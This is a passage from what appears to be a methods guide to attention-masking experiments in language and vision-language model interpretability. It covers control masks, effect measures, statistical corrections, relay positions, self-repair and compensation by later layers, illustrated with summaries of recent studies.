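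In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B that attend from the words of a request such as "Find the truck" to the right part of the image. When they masked all image tokens for these heads, the probability of the correct answer to a four-option question about a photo fell from 0.995 to 0.883. To control for the amount of attention, they also masked image tokens for 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, matched on attention to the image, and every set had a smaller effect than the selected heads. Masking image tokens for the 100 heads with the most attention to the image had no measurable effect, so the amount of attention does not explain the result.

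A control for span length used images made of four photos in a grid. It hid either the photo that showed the answer or another photo of the same size from the same heads. The probability of the correct answer was 0.33 lower when the relevant photo was hidden than when the other one was. Greying out the relevant photo completely made a difference of 0.72, so hiding it from those heads alone had nearly half that effect.

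Length needs its own control because masking a long span can harm performance even if the span contains nothing useful. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports a test with a 32,000-token prompt that included irrelevant filler. Retrieval accuracy was 96 to 99% when the model could attend to the filler, but 48 to 54% when a mask hid it, probably because the mask left a gap in positions of a kind that did not occur in training. Two spans with the same number of tokens can also differ in their number of attention edges, because more positions can attend to an early span than to a late one, so it helps to count both tokens and edges.

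Masking a neighbouring token is a simple control for masking a single key. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) stopped later positions in the prompt from attending to a token that was thought to hold part of the answer. The model kept its correct answer in 25.3% of cases, compared with 99.9% when the preceding token was masked instead. The control edges in *Deneb-Vritra* include those from an option's marker to the question or to the other options.

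The experimenter needs to know that the mask could have damaged the unrelated task used as a control. Kadir and Sonntag first used photos that showed none of the four options. The model scored close to chance on these even without the mask, so its score could not fall much. They then switched to questions that the model could answer from the text alone, shown with an irrelevant photo. Masking the image for the selected heads changed the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.00001. Masking the text for the same heads lowered it by 0.645, which confirmed that masking these heads could damage performance on the new control.

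Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, made a similar check by silencing neurons rather than edges in models that judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. Silencing the neurons with the strongest influence on this judgement had no effect on whether the model classified the speaker as a man or a woman, whereas silencing neurons selected for classifying the speaker's gender strongly affected it.

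### A well-aimed control edge

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) compares the tested edge with a control edge that differs from it in little besides its role in the hypothesis. The models had to say, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, an equally experienced Caucasian American presenter, or either for a talk on Feng Shui. In a second version of each question, an unrelated identity replaced the one associated with the topic. Floro and Benedetto measured how much this replacement changed the log-odds of answering "either" rather than naming one of the two people. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the change was 3.45.

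They selected two or three heads per model whose attention from the identities to the topic best distinguished the two versions. In these heads, they masked the edges from the related identity to the topic. As a control, they masked the edges from the other identity in the same question to the same topic, so both masks used the same heads, layers, keys and prompts.

In Mistral-7B, the first mask lowered the difference from 3.45 to 2.64, and the control raised it to 3.65. Across eight models, masking the related identity's edges lowered the difference by 9 to 23.5%. The control never lowered the difference significantly, and raised it by 5 to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. A general disturbance of these heads should lower the difference in both cases.

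The two edges may still carry different amounts of attention, since the heads were selected for attending differently when the related identity is present. Floro and Benedetto also masked the related identity's edges in random heads from the same layers, 100 times in each instruction-tuned model, and no draw matched the selected heads. But a random head may attend very little to the topic, so this control has the weakness described above. Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge that they selected the heads by the same distinction that the mask then tested. Selecting heads on some of the 66 topics and testing them on the rest would address part of this problem.

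### Huang's audit

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined what can go wrong when researchers remove attention heads one at a time. The same errors can occur when they mask edges. The main model was GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Its task was to complete a repeated list of words, for example by continuing "river table green stone. river table green" with "stone". The control was an unrelated task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

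The first error was in existing code that Huang was auditing. The code used a hook, a function attached to part of a network to read or change values as the model runs. The hook zeroed one head-sized slice of the whole attention block's output. By that point, the matrix $W_O$ has already mixed the heads, so the slice contains output from every head. To remove a single head, the hook has to zero that head's slice before $W_O$.

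The effects measured with the two hooks were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty hook ran without an error and produced a plausible ranking, so its results alone would not have revealed the problem.

With the hook corrected, accuracy was still a poor measure. GPT-2 got 0% of the sums right, so no intervention could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so its score had room to fall, but accuracy might not show a smaller loss of confidence. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by about 0.41 on average, equivalent to a fall from 44% to 29%, and a word with a probability of 29% can still be the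 model's first choice.

Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them on the other, where removing one of them had an average effect of 0.412 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The mean was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No set in either group reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

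These draws take almost no extra compute because Huang averaged effects that had already been measured for each head separately. If the experimenter masks several edges together, every draw needs its own run, since the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying, which gave 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and an average of 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a single larger run with 500 examples, planned in advance, the figure for the chosen heads fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test (p = 0.001). Arithmetic is an awkward control for GPT-2, because a change in the log-probability of an answer the model never gives is weak evidence of damage to a working ability. A second task that GPT-2 can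 do about as well as copying would give a fairer comparison.

### Accuracy, probability, log-probability and logit difference

The model's final scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities, are called logits. If $z_c$ is the logit of the correct answer and $z_w$ that of a wrong one, then

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad z_c - z_w = \log \frac{p_c}{p_w}$$

The log-probability compares the correct answer with every possible token, while the logit difference compares it with one named alternative. The logit difference is the same quantity as the margin in earlier examples where a model chose between two answers. The logit of the correct answer alone is not a usable measure, because adding the same amount to all logits leaves every probability unchanged.

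| Measure | Useful for | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Showing whether answers change | The model is near 0%, chance or 100% |
| Probability | Comparing changes on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 | The model is very confident, so that large changes in the logits hardly show |
| Log-probability | Detecting changes at the floor and near the ceiling | Probability moves to an irrelevant token, such as a different opening word |
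| Logit difference | Measuring the preference between two answers | A third answer overtakes both |

With only two possible answers, a fall of 2 in the logit difference can change the probability of the correct answer by a little or a lot. If the difference falls from 4 to 2, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the answer becomes wrong. The average change in probability over many items therefore depends mostly on items where the model was undecided.

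Zhao and colleagues required an effect on both the probability and the log-odds, which protects against results that depend on one scale. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference together with the log-probability of each answer, which shows which of the two answers changed in probability. When several answers are correct, such as any later year, *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the correct ones.

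In multiple-choice tasks, a component may help the correct answer by lowering the logits of the other options. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four options.

Accuracy and the logit difference work well together for most masking studies, with the log-probability as a check that the model still gives one of the expected answers. The experimenter should choose the main measure before running the sweep. Otherwise, with four measures available, it is easy to report the one that shows the largest drop.

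### Relative changes and confident models

Percentages can make effects look comparable when they are not. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, masked parts of a prompt in three models and reported the change in log-probability relative to its original size:

$$\Delta_{\%} = \frac{\ell_{\text{masked}} - \ell_{\text{intact}}}{|\ell_{\text{intact}}|} \times 100$$

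Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. For a confident model, $\ell$ is close to zero, so the formula divides by a small number. The invented figures below illustrate this for two models whose log-probability falls by the same 0.2.

| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, intact | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Log-probability, masked | −0.3 | −2.2 |
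| Probability, intact and masked | 0.90 and 0.74 | 0.14 and 0.11 |
| Relative change in probability | −18% | −18% |
| Relative change in log-probability | −200% | −10% |

The mask multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, but on the last line the effect looks twenty times larger in the confident model. Nishat and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the sizes of their effects across models. Measuring the change in nats avoids this problem, and so does the relative change in probability that Geva and colleagues used.

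Relative changes in a logit difference can also hide how small an effect is. In Floro and Benedetto's experiment, masking lowered the logit difference by 16.4% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and by 14.5% in its base version. The logit difference fell from 0.98 to 0.82 in the instruction-tuned model and from 0.049 to 0.042 in the base model, so the base model's drop was more than twenty times smaller. Reporting the original value, the masked value and the change between them lets readers work out any percentage they need.

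### Choosing layers on one set of items and testing on another

An experimenter who tries many windows and reports the one with the largest drop will overstate its effect. The largest of 32 independent drops will average about 4 points even if no window has any effect, when each measured drop has a standard error of 2 points. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the overstatement is somewhat smaller for them.

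Sweeping one set of edges across a 32-layer model takes 128 tests, with single layers and the three window widths from Shi and colleagues. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of 6.4 of them would be significant by chance, often in clusters because neighbouring windows share layers.

The remedy is to split the items before running anything, as Huang did. The first part is for choosing the layers, heads and edges, and the second is for testing that one choice. Related items have to stay in the same part, as when Zhao and colleagues kept all recordings of a person together. If the same city or template appears in both parts, the test is not really on new material.

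If the experimenter wants to make a claim about each of several windows, the significance threshold has to be stricter. This also requires more control draws. Kadir and Sonntag ranked each set of heads against $R$ random sets, with $b$ the number that scored at least as high:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so with 12 sets of heads to test, the best possible result was 0.57, even for a set that beat every control. Repeating the comparison with 250 random sets for the two strongest cases brought the corrected value to 0.048. In general, $m$ tests need at least $20m - 1$ random draws for a single result to pass at 0.05. That is 639 draws for 32 windows, but only 19 for one window chosen in advance.

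A single random set of heads is of little use as a control. When Kadir and Sonntag steered heads towards part of an image instead of masking them, random sets of heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with only one random set.

### What a confidence interval covers

An interval over items shows how much the measured drop would vary with a different sample of questions. Experimenters often calculate it with the bootstrap. They draw as many items as there are in the data, with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this many times. Each draw has to keep an item's intact and masked scores together, because both come from the same question. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images mislead vision-language models, used 10,000 repetitions.

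In an earlier example, masking made fifteen of a hundred answers wrong and corrected five others, so accuracy fell by 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19 points. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval is about 7 to 13 points. If several questions concern the same subject, the subject is a better unit of analysis than the question. Floro and Benedetto averaged their 847 pairs of prompts into 66 topics before testing them.

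To show that the chosen edges matter more than others, the experimenter has to compare their overall effect with the spread of effects across many control masks, and report the interval over items separately. A narrow interval over items is not enough, because any two interventions differ slightly and a test with enough items will detect the difference. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this by taking one random set of neurons at a time and comparing its effect on each item with the average effect of the other random sets. The difference was significant for 75 to 95% of the random sets.

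### Tests of the code

With the code, Huang included automatic tests that ran before the experiment and checked that the hook changed only the requested head. The following tests serve the same purpose for attention masking and take a few minutes on a small model.

- **Empty mask.** Running the masking code with no edges selected must reproduce the original outputs. Some software switches to a different attention routine when it receives a custom mask, which can change the last decimal places, so two ordinary runs should be compared first to see how closely they agree.
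- **Masked weights.** After the softmax, every masked weight must be exactly zero, and each row must still sum to one in a standard model.
- **Untouched states.** The residual stream must be unchanged below the first masked layer, and at every position before the first masked query position.
- **Number of edges.** The code should count the edges that it blocks while the model runs, and the total should match the plan. Osaka and colleagues count a mask as applied only if it blocked at least one intended edge in the passes that the model actually ran.
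- **Token positions.** Printing the text of the masked tokens for a few inputs reveals errors caused by padding, added special tokens or words split into several pieces.
- **Swapped text.** If a mask hides a span from all later positions in every layer and head, replacing the span with other text of the same number of tokens must leave the answer's logits unchanged.
- **Removal.** Once the hook is removed, the model must return to its original outputs. A hook left over from an earlier run would otherwise affect every later result, including the baseline.

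## When masking changes nothing

Suppose an experimenter stops the last position from reading "Oslo" at every layer, and the model still picks the more northerly city as often as before. The simplest explanation is that the model does not need what it stores at "Oslo". But the result could be the same even if the model does need it, because another position may have copied the information and passed it on, another key in the same head may hold an equivalent value, or later layers may make up for the loss. A few extra runs can usually distinguish these cases.

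### Relay positions

Let S be the position that holds the information, A the position that predicts the answer, and R any position between them. Masking attention from A to S at every layer stops A from reading S directly, but information from S can still reach A through R. If R reads S at one layer, A can read R at any later layer.

The number of such routes grows very quickly. With $n$ positions between S and A and $L$ layers, a route through $m$ relays uses $m$ of the positions and $m+1$ of the layers, so the total is

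$$\sum_{m=0}^{n} \binom{n}{m}\binom{L}{m+1} = \binom{n+L}{L-1}$$

One intermediate position and two layers give three routes: a direct read at either layer, and the route through R. Ten intermediate positions and 36 layers give about 13 billion routes, of which only 36 are direct. Most of these routes carry nothing useful in a trained model, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance which ones carry something useful.

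Every route starts with a later position attending to S. Hiding S from all later positions at all layers therefore blocks every route. In the larger example, this requires masking only 11 × 36 = 396 edges per head.

| Mask | Routes from S to A that stay open |
|---|---|
| A cannot read S at any layer | All routes through relays |
| R cannot read S at any layer | The direct route, and routes that start at other relays |
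| A cannot read S or R at any layer | Routes that reach A through other positions, including any that have read R |
| No later position can read S from layer $l$ on | Anything that other positions copied below layer $l$ |
| No later position can read S at any layer | None |

Even the last mask leaves the information available if it appears elsewhere in the prompt, for example if the prompt mentions Oslo twice. The model may also have computed the state at S from earlier tokens. If S is the last token of a long name, later positions can still attend to the other tokens and combine them to reconstruct the name.

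### Question first or question last

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied whether the question in a vision-language prompt should come before or after the image. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench, which counts a group of four image–question pairs as correct only if the model gets all four right. The model scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. To find out why, they blocked attention from the answer position to the question, the image or a random span of text as long as the question, at all 36 layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 250 yes-or-no items.

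| Span hidden from the answer position | Question first (57.6% intact) | Question last (58.8% intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Hiding the image had no visible effect when it came before the question, even though the model must use the picture to answer questions about it. Hiding the question also had no visible effect when it came before the image. Both results are what one would expect if the later span acts as a relay, since its tokens can attend to the earlier span and pass on information from it.

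Abhinandan and colleagues conclude in the main text that the model computes its answer from the question only when the question follows the image. In an appendix they make a narrower claim, that the mask tests only whether the answer position reads the question directly, and that information from the question can still reach it through other tokens. The data support the narrower claim, because the image tokens did pick up something from a question placed before them. For one picture and two different questions, the cosine similarity between the two sets of image states fell to 0.825 by the final layer when the question came first, but stayed at exactly 1 when it came last. Only about 5% of the change that a question caused was specific to that question, so the image tokens may relay it poorly, which would fit the lower scores. A direct test would keep the question first and hide it from every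 later position, including the image tokens. If accuracy then fell to 50%, the model had been using the question.

The intact scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a loss of 5.6 points is almost two-thirds of what the model could lose before reaching that level. The 95% interval for that loss is 2.0 to 9.6 points. An interval of similar width around the losses of zero would include losses of 3 points or more, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

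Blocking the relay positions as well makes the result harder to interpret. With the question placed first, Abhinandan and colleagues also hid the image from the whole span after the question, and accuracy fell by 20.4 points, to about 37%. If the mask had only removed information, the model should have been guessing rather than wrong most of the time, so the mask must have disrupted it in some other way too. The researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

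### Distracting images that act through the text

In *Back to the Question*, masking relays improves the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about one image while the prompt also contained five irrelevant ones. The experimenters selected 2,323 questions that the model got right with the relevant image alone and wrong with all six, then blocked attention to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17.

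Hiding these images from the last position alone fixed 3% of the failures. Hiding them from all text positions fixed 47%, and hiding them from every position fixed 56%. The distraction reached the answer mainly through the text positions, and a test of the last position alone would have missed nearly all of it. The text mask did little general damage. Of the 4,118 questions that the model had answered correctly despite the distractors, it got only 5% wrong with the mask. Another mask, which stopped image tokens from reading anything before their own image, fixed 10% of the failures but made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

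Extending the text mask to all 28 layers raised the share of repaired failures only from 47% to 57%. Irrelevant images can still affect the answer through the relevant image, whose tokens can attend to any irrelevant image that comes before them. The length of the prompt also lowers accuracy somewhat. Five irrelevant images lowered average accuracy by 13.3 points, and five plain black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2.

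### Finding the relays

A relay can be a word that has no bearing on the task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. The prompt listed the tree's edges, the goal leaf and the root. The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. At the last position, it climbed from the goal towards the root, one edge per layer after the first, so it could cover at most five edges this way.

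For longer paths, the model also worked backwards from other nodes at the same time. It stored these pieces of path at positions whose own tokens it no longer needed, such as commas, and joined them at the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call the storage positions register tokens. When they replaced the states at the register tokens after layer 4 with states from another tree, the model's preference for the correct next node was unaffected on paths of up to four edges, barely changed on paths of five, and clearly weakened on longer ones. An experimenter who tested only short paths would have concluded that the register tokens were unnecessary, and one who chose relay positions by the meaning of their tokens would probably not have tried the commas.

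To search systematically for relays, one can hide S from all later positions, then let one group of positions at a time read S again. Any group that restores performance can serve as a relay. This works better than adding masks one by one, because if two relays are interchangeable, masking only one of them changes nothing. It also works when R passes the information to a second relay. Letting R read S again is enough, since the rest of the chain was never masked. If several relays each carry part of the information, each group will restore only part of the performance.

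### Equivalent values in one head

The softmax can hide the effect of a mask within a single head, as in the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Self-repair can also be partial. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 with the same values, so the head outputs 0.98. Masking either of the first two keys alone raises the other's weight to about 0.96 and lowers the output by only about 0.02. Masking both lowers the output by 0.98, about 25 times the sum of the separate effects.

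Experimenters often use gradients to screen thousands of edges without running a mask for each. Gradients miss the same edges. Let $Y$ be the score of the answer, $s_j$ the attention score of key $j$ and $a_j$ its weight. As before, $G_j$ is the gradient of $Y$ with respect to that weight, and $\bar{G}$ the average of these gradients weighted by attention. Edin and colleagues' result can then be written as

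$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})$$

Raising one key's score raises its weight and lowers all the others. If the other keys are just as useful, the gain and the loss cancel. In the example, taking the head's output as $Y$, the gradient for the first key's weight, $G_j$, is 1 and $\bar{G}$ is 0.98, so the gradient for its score is only 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for the score shrinks towards zero as the keys that contribute differently lose their weight.

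Wahba and colleagues' formula for estimating a mask's effect avoids the problem if the experimenter applies it to a set of keys. For the first key alone, it gives 0.0098/0.51, or about 0.02. For the first two together, it gives 0.0196/0.02 = 0.98, the correct joint effect. An experimenter can therefore screen pairs of keys in a head with little more computation than single keys, as long as the answer's score depends roughly linearly on the head's output.

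To measure how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues examined the 1% of attention weights with the largest estimated contributions. They counted a case whenever at least two keys had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, on a fact-checking task, masking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each alone.

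The comparison covers only cases selected because the theory predicts such a gap, so it confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence of its overall importance. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which were chosen only to get a manageable set of examples. A mask over a whole name already covers equivalent values at the name's own tokens, so the danger comes from equivalent values outside the mask, for example at a second mention of the name, a pronoun or a relay.

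Their own remedy is to compute the gradient as if the softmax had a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third key, which holds something different, then has more influence, so the gradient is no longer close to zero. They add that the joint effect is the right quantity only if the change under study would affect all the interchangeable scores at once. This condition is met when the claim is that the model needs the information, wherever the head gets it from. Testing a claim about one particular edge requires the separate effect.

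### Later layers that compensate

The best-known measurements of compensation by later layers come from experiments in 2023 and 2024 that removed whole layers or heads. McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual statements. At the last position, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, layer 20 contributed much more after they replaced layer 18's output. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

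In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, which is enough to hide an effect on accuracy. Suppose a layer contributes 2 to a margin of 1.5. Without compensation, removing the layer would lower the margin to −0.5 and make the answer wrong. With 70% restored, the margin falls only to 0.9 and the answer stays correct. An experimenter who recorded the margin would still see the drop of 0.6. McGrath and colleagues also report 92% for layer 23, but that is the share of variance that compensation explains, not the share of the logit it restores.

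The compensation had two causes. Later attention layers contributed more, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. The feed-forward blocks mattered more when the replacement was deeper in the network, and after a replacement at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of the compensation. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

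Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models in several families as the models processed ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for the removal, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. A measured drop therefore cannot be corrected by a standard factor.

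Part of the compensation comes from the normalisation before the final prediction, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the removal, $z$ is the logit of the correct token and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct effect, then, with no other later component responding,

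$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose $z$ is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the size shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero can cause more of this compensation than replacing it with output from other text, so they suggest either avoiding zeroing or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

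They also traced the feed-forward response to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution. The neurons that compensated differed between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter can't prevent the compensation by switching off a fixed set of neurons.

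### Backups and counterweights

In earlier toy models from McGrath and colleagues, a component that seemed to compensate for the removal of an earlier one was either a backup, which took over once the earlier one was gone, or a counterweight, which had been cancelling it all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. On a task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account were counterweights.

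Removing the first component can cause the same small drop whether the later component is a counterweight or a backup. The two differ in the unmasked run, where a counterweight's contribution is negative and a backup's is close to zero.

Both can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the retrieved token suppressed it less. By the tenth removal this suppression had almost stopped, so reducing it further could compensate for little more. This is one reason why removing many components together can do more damage than their separate effects suggest.

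The same experimenters also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input of selected later heads. The backup heads then contributed no more than usual, so their response must depend on more than this direct input. Holding the later heads' outputs at their unmasked values is therefore a safer way to rule out compensation than correcting one of their inputs.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that when a block was removed from this hybrid vision model, how much the model compensated depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. If masking in language models works the same way, later layers may compensate for the tested edges but not for matched control edges whose masking causes an equally large disturbance. The tested edges would then look less important than they are.

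### A published null: planning a path

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used masking to argue that a transformer does not plan paths. They trained three-layer models to find a reward in new environments from a record of earlier exploration. The environments were either five-by-five grids or mazes shaped like binary trees, with seven levels and 127 places. Each context token recorded one move: the starting place, the action, the place reached and any reward. A query token at the end gave the current place, and the model had to choose the next action.

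For each place between the current one and the goal, Fang and Rajan blocked the query token from reading any context token that involved that place. They masked one layer at a time and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, averaged over 50 environments. This loss rises when the model gives the correct action a lower probability. Hiding the intermediate places did not raise it. Fang and Rajan reasoned that a model that plans a path has to retrieve the places along it when it decides, and concluded that this model does not plan that way. The mask could affect the loss, since in the grid the loss rose when they hid places near the current one or the goal at layer 2.

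The context tokens could still read one another. Suppose the route runs from A through B and C to D. Hiding C from the query removes the moves from B to C and from C to D, but not the moves between A and B. A move between A and B that comes after the hidden tokens in the record may already contain information from them. A long random walk that keeps returning to the same places will often include such a move. The query can then learn the right direction from a token about the query's own place.

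When only one layer is masked at a time, the query can also still read the same tokens at the other two. Testing every combination of the three layers takes only eight runs, including the unmasked one. In the grid, hiding a single place may not disturb a plan either, because there are usually several shortest routes (20 for a goal three steps to the right and three steps up). In the tree there is only one route, but in all except six of the 127 places the best action is to move back towards the root, which the model does by default. It doesn't need a path to make decisions at those places, so masking should not raise the loss there.

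Fang and Rajan's other experiments on the tree suggest that the context tokens do compute the route. They looked at decisions on the path from the root to the goal, the only places where the model has to pick a branch. When they let the query attend only to tokens about the current place at the last layer, the output did not change. When they further restricted it to the tokens whose moves were off the path to the goal, the output got worse. The tokens about the current place must therefore already contain information about where the goal is, which they can only have got from other tokens.

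A probe could also decode from a context token whether its move was on the path. The probe became accurate first for moves near the goal and moves furthest from it, and later for those in between. Fang and Rajan infer that the context tokens assemble the path before the query token attends to them. If so, the context tokens are relays, and the null result shows only that the query token does not assemble the path itself. Fang and Rajan partly intend this narrower claim, since they define decision time as the computation at the query token. But their statement that the model does not use path planning is too broad for the tree mazes, where the model appears to assemble the path in advance.

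The case against planning is stronger in the grid. By layer 2, a probe could read the direction to the goal from the query's state. Hiding places near the current one or the goal did damage at the same layer. The model also took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests where its record contained only a detour, compared with 2% expected by chance. These shortcuts often led through places it had never visited, so it had no recorded moves to follow. A comparison of two positions on a map explains this better than a chain of recorded moves, although the model probably needed the moves between neighbouring places to build the map.

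Two further experiments would test the tree result more directly. One is to hide an intermediate place from every token at every layer. Because this model has no positional embeddings, this is equivalent to deleting the relevant moves from the record. If the model still picks the right branch with a gap in the path, it does not need that place. This test would work best on the version that Fang and Rajan trained on places with unrelated codes, since similar codes for neighbouring places might help the model connect the places on either side of the gap.

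The other experiment is to end the record right after the first reward. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the moves before the rewarded one could not contain information about where the reward is. If the model still chose the right branch, it must have computed the path at either the token with the reward or the query.

### Following up a null result

Before looking for hidden routes, an experimenter should check that the mask covered the intended edges and that performance without it was high enough to fall. The test may also have been too small to detect an effect. If a mask makes 10 of 250 correct answers wrong and corrects 10 others, accuracy doesn't change, but the 95% interval for the change still extends about 3.5 percentage points in each direction. An experimenter should decide in advance how large a drop would matter and use enough questions to detect it.

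The next run should mask S from all later positions at every layer, which blocks all relays at once. If performance falls, the model needs S, and the next step is to find the relays. If performance doesn't change, the remaining explanations are that the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt or that later components compensate for the mask. The table lists what to look for and which run to try next.

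| Why performance held | What the experimenter sees | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| A relay passes the information on | Hiding S from A alone does nothing, but hiding it from all later positions lowers performance | Let one group of positions at a time read S again |
| Another key in the same head has an equivalent value | The masked key had a large weight, but the head's output barely changed | Mask the keys with similar values together |
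| A reads S at another layer | Narrow windows do nothing, but masking A's edge to S at all layers lowers performance | Widen the window, or mask the suspected layers together |
| Later components compensate | The head's output changed a lot, but the margin changed little | Hold later components at their unmasked values |

When the values are equivalent, the experimenter can also set the masked weight to zero without rescaling the others, so that they do not grow to compensate. To test whether later components are compensating, the experimenter can start by holding the normalisation factor fixed, since that is easiest. If performance drops only when later components are held fixed, this does not show that the model needs the edge, because performance holds without it in normal operation.

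Activation patching is a useful cross-check because it leaves all the attention edges open. The experimenter replaces the state at "Oslo" with the state at "Rome" from another prompt and checks whether the model answers as if the prompt had said "Rome". The replacement must happen at an early layer, before other positions have copied anything from the name, and must cover every token of every mention. If the answer changes to match the patch even though masking A's edge to S had no effect, the information reaches A by a route the mask left open. Patching a suspected relay in the same way tests whether it carries the city. If neither patching S nor hiding S from all later positions changes the margin, there is good evidence that the model does not need that state on these inputs.

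Joint masks should grow one step at a time, with a matched control of the same size at each step. A mask over S, several relays and all layers removes much more of the model's normal input than a mask on one edge, so if performance falls, the size of the mask may be the reason.

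## When masking disturbs more than its target

Suppose an experimenter blocks attention from the last position to "Oslo", and accuracy falls to chance. The model may have relied on the information stored there. But the mask may also have put the model in an off-distribution state, one it never reaches on ordinary inputs, and this may have disrupted later layers. Accuracy can fall for this reason even if the model doesn't use the information at "Oslo".

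*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, distinguishes two effects of replacing an internal value, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of whatever the value conveyed about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement misleads later layers, either because they process the input as if it were a different one or because they receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion is evidence that the model needed the original value. An attention mask can also cause spoofing, because it replaces the head's output with a rescaled average over the remaining keys. Later layers still receive what looks like information, but it comes from positions the head may normally ignore.

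### Attention sinks

The risk of spoofing is greatest when a mask covers an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other common language models. Separators and punctuation can also be sinks, and so can background patches in image models. A widely discussed explanation, already mentioned for BERT's separator token, is that a head with nothing useful to collect can put its attention on the sink and output almost nothing.

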